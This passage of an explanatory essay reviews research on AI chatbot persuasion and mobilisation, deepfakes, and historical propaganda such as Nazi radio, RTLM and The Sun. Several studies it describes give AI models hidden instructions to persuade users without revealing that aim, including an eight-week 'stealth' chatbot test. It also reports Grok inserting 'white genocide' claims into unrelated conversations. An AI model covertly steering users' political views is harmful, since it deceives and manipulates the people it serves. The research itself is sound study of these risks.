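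In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the models moved the other side's voters by about 10 points. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that about one in ten respondents there switched when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. Some people change their answers to such questions without any persuasion, so the conversations may not have caused every switch.

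The American effect was probably smaller partly because voters already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, as they did about Elizabeth Warren in the deepfake experiment. The *Science* paper cites earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect was also above 10 points in a separate Massachusetts test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

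Talking to a model that favoured their own candidate strengthened people's preferences only slightly. Flattering evidence can harden views in this way, though some of the effect may have gone unmeasured because people already near the top of the scale had little room to move. People shifted more when an openly partisan chatbot argued for the candidate they opposed, moving towards that candidate. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

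Here too, models were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. They were also more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personalities. The researchers told every model to stick to the facts, and most claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the American experiment, the less accurate side was also less persuasive.

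### Chatbots against campaign videos

Campaigns already have ways to persuade people, so a chatbot adds to the danger only if it works better, costs less or reaches different people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven early comparisons with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 SD). Results varied widely between the studies, several of which used GPT-3, a far weaker model than current ones.

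Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others talked to one of four AI models that argued for the same policy. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3.

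In a second comparison, on the minimum wage, the human video showed up as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a result from their own earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The models had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the video after the adjustment and 9.7 before it, so it is uncertain how much larger the models' effect was on this issue.

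The comparison also gave the models more time. A typical conversation had seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. This design is reasonable for measuring how a chatbot can affect someone who talks to it, but it doesn't show that AI writes better arguments than campaign staff do. A campaign can also show a short video to people who would never agree to a conversation.

These percentages count people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with the British study's average movements along a scale.

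The second experiment, in November 2025, assigned 6,157 people either to models that argued against their existing view or to a control group. It also tested whether the British study's instruction to use facts made newer models more persuasive.

| Model | Effect with a plain instruction (percentage points) | Effect with the instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
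| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Averaged over both instructions, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, as in the first experiment. The models hardly ever refused to argue their assigned side, and Chen and colleagues found only one refusal in the second experiment, by Claude.

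They also had an AI model rate the use of ten persuasion strategies in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with how much people changed their views. Suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action once someone has started to agree, so the change of mind may have come first.

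These results qualify the idea that people simply respond to the number of facts. Models were less persuasive without facts in both the election and the conspiracy experiments, but adding more facts may not make every model more persuasive. A model may become harder to follow or lose other qualities that made it convincing. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, compared with hundreds in the British study, but they used newer models.

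### From opinions to petitions

A change of opinion matters to a campaign mainly if people act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured action directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. They assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Participants said how much they supported the petition, then most talked to a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign it without revealing that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics. The conversations lasted about seven minutes.

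Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign. They could stop at any point. This tests action better than asking people what they would do.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, with newer models and instructions designed to produce action, it raised the share by 19.7 points, but average support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD. If support follows a bell curve, a typical treated person would support the petition more than about 56 per cent of the control group did, which seems a small change in opinion beside such a large change in behaviour.

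The conversation had less effect on more demanding actions. Participants in the first experiment could give part of a bonus payment to the organisation, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8 pence. They could also raise money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI about the petition clicked only 2.3 more times on average. That effect was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The conversation had a larger effect on a choice that cost participants nothing. It raised the share who left money with the organisation, instead of switching it to another charity, by 11.3 percentage points.

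Facts were good at changing opinions but no better than other approaches at producing signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the two raised signing by nearly the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second, facts were again among the best ways to change attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A model free to combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

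Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, these figures can't rule out a moderate relationship. The first has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second is less precise. Facts repeatedly failed to produce extra signatures, which is more convincing evidence that changing opinions and prompting action are different tasks.

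Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings were already too high to rise much, and concluded that this did not explain the difference.

### Harm without a change of mind

A manipulator can affect politics by mobilising people who already agree with a cause, without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that 40 per cent of a town supports a cause and a tenth of those supporters act on it, so 4 per cent of the town acts. A persuasion campaign that wins over another 5 per cent of the town, who then act at the same rate, raises the total to 4.5 per cent. A mobilisation campaign that changes no opinions but doubles the share of supporters who act raises it to 8 per cent.

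An opinion poll, like many experiments on AI persuasion, would detect the first campaign but miss the second. In the American election study, for example, people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate barely changed their preference. But the petition experiments suggest that such people may be the easiest to move to action, and a rating of the two candidates can't show whether someone has become more likely to vote, donate or join a protest.

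A mobilisation campaign has less need for convincing fabricated evidence because its audience already accepts the claim, but a forged clip may still help by making supporters angry. In the second petition experiment, every strategy tested increased signing, including instructing the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and none required the model to lie.

The experiments don't show that AI could start a riot or change who turns out on election day. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, and participants were asked to sign immediately after a conversation they were paid to have. The weak result of the clicking task suggests that the effect shrinks quickly once an action takes effort. The study also had no group that received the same appeal from a human or in a leaflet, so we can't tell how much of the effect depended on AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their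 results with earlier petition experiments, some of which used face-to-face canvassers. Their effects were similar to or larger than many of the earlier ones, but the campaigns differed in many ways.

### Distrust of the chatbot

In the election experiments, people who knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them still changed their views. Whether they believe it sides with their political opponents matters more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to persuade participants of the view most academic economists hold, while remaining truthful.

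Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the other party. The stronger of two versions of this message also described the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger version, which reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40). The share who abandoned their view completely was 34 per cent among people who saw no message and 22 per cent among those who saw the stronger version.

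The warning made people write more and argue back more, with little sign that they simply stopped paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning best explains this. It could also be reasonable distrust of a slanted source. The warning worked whether or not the person's own party tended to hold the misconception, which counts slightly against the idea that people were simply defending party positions.

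Even after the stronger warning, nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained. The chatbot in this experiment was correcting mistakes, so the warning made accurate information less persuasive. A politician who convinces supporters that AI models are biased could likewise make them harder for any chatbot to persuade, whether it is truthful or spreading propaganda.

Education may be a less partisan defence. Orchinik and Rand reported in 2026 that a short literacy lesson also helped people resist AI persuasion.

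## What sustained propaganda and famous forgeries did outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments so far exposed people to a message once, for a few minutes. Propagandists repeat themselves for years, often to people who hear little from the other side. With repetition, a small effect in a survey could build into a large one, or it could fade before the next message.

Suppose that each weekly broadcast moves listeners by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and that 90 per cent of the effect survives from one week to the next. The total eventually settles at

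1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 points

Suppose a weekly propaganda broadcast shifts belief by 1 point each time. If 90% of the accumulated effect survives each week, the total levels off at 10 points. If only half survives, it levels off at 2 points. An experiment with a single broadcast would record 1 point in both cases. If the broadcasts stopped, the 10-point effect would shrink to about 4 points within eight weeks. These figures assume that the fiftieth broadcast is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful.

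In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how persuasion fades over time and builds up with repeated exposure, using material from Fox News, a conservative American channel, and MSNBC, a liberal one. People who watched an MSNBC clip about breaking up big technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more companies, on average, than people who watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23. The build-up experiment was inconclusive, because two Fox articles could plausibly have had anything from minus five to nearly six times the effect of one. A proper test would need at least 12,000 participants, even if the second article had as much effect as the first.

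Natural experiments can cover much longer periods. When hills block a radio signal or a scandal drives a newspaper out of a city, researchers can compare the affected places with similar places nearby. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used the positions of American cable channels, since people watch a channel more when it has a low number. They estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its position. Such comparisons work only if whatever changed people's exposure has no other link to their politics.

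### Nazi radio

German radio carried almost no politics until 1929, then supported the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime. It began supporting the Nazis after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated how strong the signal was in each district and compared voting in places with good and bad reception.

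Where people could hear the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly while the programmes opposed the party and faster once they supported it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9. The reversal is good evidence that the content mattered, because a district's wealth or geography did not reverse when the programmes did. On these figures, radio accounts for about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933, when the Nazis were also attacking their opponents' meetings and arresting Communist leaders.

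The clearest test of hardening comes from the years of the Nazi dictatorship. During the Black Death of the fourteenth century, people in many German towns murdered their Jewish neighbours, who were rumoured to have poisoned wells. Earlier research had found that these towns were still unusually antisemitic in the twentieth century. Adena and colleagues therefore used the medieval pogroms to gauge how receptive a town would be to Nazi broadcasts.

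They measured antisemitic behaviour mainly by the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after Germans had denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters that people in each town sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. Across all towns, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised deportations by 21 per cent and letters by 22 per cent. The effects were 2.6 to 3.8 times as large in towns where there had been a medieval pogrom. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, the same increase in signal reduced deportations by 28 per cent and letters by 45 per cent.

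If these acts reflect people's views, the broadcasts hardened existing hostility in some towns and backfired in others. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who heard claims they knew to be false concluded, as an unbiased listener could, that the regime was worse than they had thought.

However, these acts may not reflect people's views. Radio could have encouraged existing antisemites by showing them that nobody would punish a denunciation. Adena and colleagues reply that such reassurance could not have reduced denunciations anywhere, so at least part of the effect must have come from people changing their minds. Deportations might also have fallen because Jews who heard the broadcasts fled, but that would not explain the drop in letters.

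The evidence for backfire is weaker than the evidence that radio worked best where antisemitism was already strong. When Adena and colleagues used the far-right vote in 1924 to measure antisemitism, radio again had a larger effect in the more antisemitic places. But where that vote was lowest, radio usually had no detectable effect rather than a negative one. The backfire result therefore depends mainly on the measure based on medieval pogroms, and whatever prevented a pogrom in a town in 1349 may also have made that town different in other ways. The counts were also small, averaging fewer than two letters per town.

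### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

At least 500,000 Tutsis died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of them killed by people from their own village. The radio station RTLM, set up by extremists from the Hutu majority, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's effect by comparing the number of people prosecuted for genocide in villages with better and worse reception, which varied with Rwanda's hilly terrain.

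Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to the broadcasts, or 10 per cent of the total. Their effect on organised militias was proportionally larger. The station added an estimated 6,000 militia members and accomplices in villages that received its signal, and another 16,000 as violence spread to neighbouring villages. Together they make up nearly 30 per cent of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence.

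These estimates measure what people did and don't show how many came to hate Tutsis because of the radio. Someone who already hated Tutsis or wanted their property could have joined in after learning that it was safe. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that persuasion played a limited role. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, the political scientist Scott Straus concluded from such interviews that RTLM had "catalyzed some key actors" and "coordinated elites". Those people then recruited others face to face.

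Critics have objected that the study measured who could receive RTLM, not who listened to it. If listening was only loosely related to reception, the true effect of listening could be larger than the estimate. A more serious concern is that reception may have been correlated with something else that affected the killing. Hills that block a signal, for example, can also slow down armed men. Yanagizawa-Drott found no similar effect for a radio station that did not call for genocide, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The direction of the result seems more secure than the figure of 10 per cent.

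### The city that stopped reading *The Sun*

A boycott in Liverpool shows what can happen when people stop receiving a steady message. In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. *The Sun*, then Britain's most popular tabloid, falsely blamed the supporters and accused them of robbing the dead. People across Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying the paper, and the boycott has lasted for decades.

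*The Sun* also strongly opposed the European Union and became known for "Euromyths", invented or distorted stories such as the claim that Brussels wanted to ban bendy bananas. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, classified 92 per cent of a sample of the newspaper's editorials on the EU as negative. Because the boycott had nothing to do with Europe, they could compare attitudes in Merseyside with those in the rest of northern England before and after 1989.

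The share of Merseyside respondents who said they read *The Sun* fell from 18 to 7 per cent. Support for leaving the EU fell by 11 percentage points compared with the rest of the north, with estimates from other versions of the analysis ranging from 7 to 17. The fall was largest among unskilled workers, who had been the most likely to read the paper, and the difference was also marked among people who grew up during the boycott. In the 2016 referendum, Merseyside's Leave vote was 8 to 9 points lower than expected from its 1975 vote and the pattern in the rest of the north.

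An 11-point effect looks too large to have come only from people who gave up the paper. They made up about 11 per cent of the population, so every one of them would have had to switch from supporting leaving to opposing it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 points. Former readers may also have influenced friends and family, and many switched to the *Daily Mirror*, which was friendlier to the EU.

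Hillsborough may also have changed Liverpool's politics in ways unrelated to newspapers. Foos and Bischof checked several rival explanations. One was extra EU money for Merseyside, but that came only from 1994, after most of the change in opinion. It is harder to rule out the effect of the disaster itself, which gave the city good reason to distrust the police and the national press.

If the estimate is roughly right, years of slanted coverage can move opinion much further than a single article. Foos and Bischof think such coverage works best on a new issue, when readers hear mainly one side and haven't yet formed strong views. Many people bought *The Sun* for its sport and celebrity news, so they encountered its views on Europe without looking for them.

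### Fox viewers who watched CNN

Convinced partisans are harder to persuade. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel that was much more critical of President Trump. They reported the results in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). According to CJR (2022), an American journalism magazine, the study included about 800 people, 92 per cent of them Republicans. The treatment group of more than 300 people received $15 an hour and watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

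After a month, these viewers were 6 percentage points less likely than the control group to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. Yale Alumni Magazine also reports that their support for voting by mail was 7 points higher. They thought less of Trump and were more aware of bias at Fox, but they did not change parties. CJR reports no change in their views on race, climate or policing.

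Most of the Fox viewers had distrusted CNN, but they learned from it anyway. If opposing news usually made partisans harden their views, a month of it should have pushed them further to the right. Part of the explanation may be what Broockman and Kalla call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as channels choosing which facts to report according to whether they help their side. Fox viewers were therefore hearing some of the facts CNN reported for the first time.

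After the payments stopped, most viewers went back to Fox, and a survey two months later found that the effects had "largely receded", according to a passage from the study quoted in News Literacy Matters (2022). The viewers may have forgotten what they learned, or Fox may have persuaded them back. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because almost nobody gave up both channels. Either would fit the Liverpool result, where both the boycott and the difference in opinion continued.

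For *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in Turkey. Over seven months, they got people to follow online news sources from the other side of politics, and found signs that participants' views became more moderate.

### Why campaigns achieve so little

Election campaigns usually have much smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact such as a visit, call or leaflet had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect had usually gone by election day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where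 voters can't simply follow their party.

Advertisements do slightly better when researchers measure their effects immediately. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential race, on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the low average wasn't the result of a large backfire in one party offsetting persuasion in another.

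These results are compatible with the larger effects of Nazi radio and *The Sun*. By the autumn of an American presidential election, voters know the candidates, most have a party, and each side answers the other's advertisements. The Nazis had silenced their rivals on the radio by March 1933, and readers of *The Sun* read mostly one side of a subject they had thought little about. Persuasion has most often failed under the conditions of a close national race, so a forger has a better chance of changing minds by spending years on a neglected issue or by controlling the news.

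### *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*

The effect of a single famous forgery is harder to measure, because the forgery usually reaches the whole country, leaving no comparable group that never heard of it. Historians can establish who endorsed it and when, but not how many people changed their minds.

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forged record of Jewish leaders planning to take over the world. It first appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1903. The publisher, Pavel Krushevan, had helped incite a pogrom in Kishinev a few months earlier, so in this case, at least, the hostility came before the text.

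After the Russian Revolution, opponents of the Bolsheviks carried the *Protocols* abroad, where it also reached people with less fixed views. In May 1920, *The Times* of London asked whether the *Protocols* might be genuine and called for an investigation. In the United States, a newspaper owned by the car maker Henry Ford based a long series of articles on it.

*The Times* exposed the forgery in August 1921. Its correspondent Philip Graves showed that the forger had copied whole passages from an 1864 French satire on Napoleon III that had nothing to do with Jews. Ford's newspaper went on attacking Jews for years, and he apologised only in 1927, while facing a libel suit.

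Committed antisemites found reasons to keep believing in the *Protocols* after it was exposed as a forgery. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler claimed that a liberal newspaper's repeated complaints that the text was forged were the best proof that it was genuine. The newspaper would have objected whether the text was genuine or not, so by Bayes' rule its complaints were almost no evidence either way. Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, wrote in a 1924 diary entry that he thought the *Protocols* was a forgery but believed in its inner truth. The defence of the AI-generated picture of a girl after Hurricane Helene was similar.

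Men like Krushevan and Hitler already hated Jews, and the *Protocols* gave them a text to cite. *The Times*'s hesitation in 1920 suggests that the book could also make less hostile readers suspicious of Jews, at least until the forgery was exposed. There were no opinion polls, though, and sales figures don't show what buyers believed before or after reading it. The radio study comes closest to a test, since German stations constantly broadcast the story of a worldwide Jewish conspiracy from 1939. But that was one message among many, and most of the behaviour in the study came before then.

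### The Zinoviev letter

On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter that seemed to come from Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International. The letter urged British communists to prepare for revolution and build support inside the army. Britain's first Labour government had recently signed treaties with the Soviet Union, and its opponents were already accusing it of being soft on communism. The Foreign Office had formally protested to Moscow about the letter, which made it look genuine.

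The Conservatives won by a landslide, and many Labour supporters blamed the letter. The results don't clearly support them:

| Party | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 | Vote share, 1923 (%) | Vote share, 1924 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 258 | 412 | 38.0 | 46.8 |
| Labour | 191 | 151 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Liberal | 158 | 40 | 29.7 | 17.8 |

Labour lost seats but gained about a million votes, partly because it put up more candidates. The Liberals collapsed, and many of their former voters seem to have moved to the Conservatives. The letter may have frightened some of them into switching, but the Liberals also contested over 100 fewer seats than in 1923, and the Conservatives had been likely to win before the letter appeared. Turnout rose from 71 to 77 per cent, so the letter might have mobilised people who already feared Labour without changing anybody's opinion. Newspapers across the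 country carried the story at once, so there are no unexposed districts for a comparison like the one in Liverpool.

The outgoing Labour cabinet could not establish whether the letter was authentic, and the new Conservative government declared that it was. In a 1999 report, the Foreign Office's chief historian, Gill Bennett, concluded that it was almost certainly a forgery. By then most of the people who had voted in 1924 were dead, so it was far too late to test what a correction would have done.

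## How often persuasive or fabricated material reaches people

The Nazis and the editors of *The Sun* could reach millions of people who had switched on the radio or bought the paper for other reasons. Someone with a forged video or a persuasive chatbot still has to find an audience, a step that most experiments on AI persuasion leave out.

### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when their conversations gave it an opportunity. They built a chatbot with the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422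 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without those instructions. During the final survey, 632 of these people also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs or money. They secretly instructed the model to wait for such an opening, add one or two sentences making its case, and do so at most once per conversation.

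| | Eight weeks of quiet arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

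The effect of the quiet arguments is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below 0 to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance. Weekly surveys did not clearly show the effect growing with repetition, as it might with a weekly propaganda broadcast.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the treatment group. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all participants. Even then, 40 per cent of the treatment group never encountered it.

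If that were the only reason, people who did receive the argument should have moved about as far as those who had the open conversation. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the effect on those it reached was about

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

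Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.068 SD among the people reached, less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation. Had those people moved by 0.36 SD, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the average effect, and it fell by about another four-fifths because the brief mentions were less persuasive than the open conversation. Hearing a few more brief mentions didn't seem to increase persuasion. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

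The tenfold gap in the table probably overstates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while some of the quiet arguments were weeks old. They dropped a planned follow-up survey that would have shown how much of the conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained. If it faded as fast as the effects in the large British experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still four times the effect of the quiet arguments.

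On average, neither method hardened people's views. The quiet arguments also had about the same effect on people with strong views as on those with weak ones.

Compared with the control group, users of the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.11 SD. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to push harder and so risk detection. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and the episode soon made the news.

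Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on the topic should be easy to change, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features made it harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, the models had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A determined company could also feed its chatbot slanted sources, which the experiment did not test.

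Users sometimes raise politics with chatbots themselves. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. But one conversation is enough to look up a candidate. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. A slanted answer about a little-known local candidate might have more influence than a passing remark about basic income, though we can't tell from the experiment how much.

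### Counting deepfakes in an election

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) examined 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The posts dated from 24 to 29 April 2025, which covered the last days of the campaign, the vote and the day after. An automatic detector classified 5.9 per cent of the images as deepfakes. About half of those were harmless or unrelated to politics, such as artwork and memes.

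Deepfakes made up 7.9 per cent of the images from X but received 0.5 per cent of the views. On average, a post with a deepfake therefore got about a seventeenth as many views as a post without one. Politically harmful deepfakes accounted for 0.1 per cent of views. Most of the accounts that posted many deepfakes had few followers. Deepfakes made up 9.2 per cent of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 3.9 per cent of those posted by left-leaning accounts.

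The detector makes too few mistakes to change this result. In a test on images from the same platforms, it caught 77.9 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of genuine images. At those rates, the true share of deepfakes would be about 6.6 per cent, and about one in eight flagged images would be genuine. A more serious limitation is that the study covered only still images, not video or audio. It also left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

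Realistic fabrications that looked like news photographs were less common than harmless fakes, but they attracted more views than most other political deepfakes. Livernoche and colleagues therefore worry more about a few believable images than about a large number of fakes.

### The fakes that spread widely

A few fakes can reach millions of people even when the average is low. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, published between January 2025 and March 2026, about content that might have involved AI. Twenty-two of the items in those articles had at least a million views. An image of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey had more than 11 million on X, and a fake picture of the dead sex offender Jeffrey Epstein alive in Israel had over 6 million.

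These figures don't measure how far a typical fake spreads, because fact-checkers look for claims that are already spreading or seem likely to cause harm. Full Fact's verdict on whether AI was involved was unequivocal in only 33 of the 112 cases. Many of the viewers were outside Britain, and one person can account for several views.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that more than half of the items with a million views or more had little or no potential to cause specific harm, for example because viewers had no reason to act on them. By contrast, a fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing his defection to a rival party had only about 2,000 views, but journalists discussed it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Its view count excludes people who heard about it that way.

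### From the 2024 elections to the 2026 midterms

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, although many commentators had predicted a wave of AI deception before the elections. Some candidates had used AI openly to translate speeches, for example, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The paper also cites a count by the News Literacy Project in which cheapfakes about the American election were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

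AI did not drive the spread of the two biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks either, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by PolitiFact. One claimed that immigrants were eating pets, and the other misrepresented the government's response to two hurricanes. But a researcher who worked on the liar's dividend experiments told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to have stirred up hostility between the parties and helped entrench misleading impressions of candidates. That would be a form of hardening, though he was giving an impression rather than a measurement.

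By 2026 American campaigns were paying to show voters AI-generated material. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI had been found by May, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September there were at least 164, at a cost of just under $80 million. According to Xinhua, the project had counted 220 by October, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total and reports that groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90 per cent of the advertisements.

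This spending makes the situation different from 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI makes false material cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, so it would have little effect. But a campaign with a large budget can buy distribution. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one online advertisement received millions of views. It showed an AI-generated James Talarico in a dress, singing a *Sound of Music* parody about transgender children.

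Few viewers could have thought that Talarico really sang this. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, because deception could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. How far such content spreads then depends largely on whether it fits its social setting. Other advertisements were harder to recognise as AI-made. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

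The spending totals include harmless uses of AI as well as deception, and they miss advertisements in which nobody noticed the AI. They show that campaigns bought a great deal of exposure, but not that it changed votes. Ordinary advertisements move opinions of presidential candidates very little, and nothing in these figures suggests that AI-made ones have a larger effect.

### Did a deepfake decide the Slovak election?

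People who think a deepfake has already changed an election result often cite Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording began to spread. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak rules limit campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Smer, former prime minister Robert Fico's party, won 22.9 per cent of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia won 18.0 per cent.

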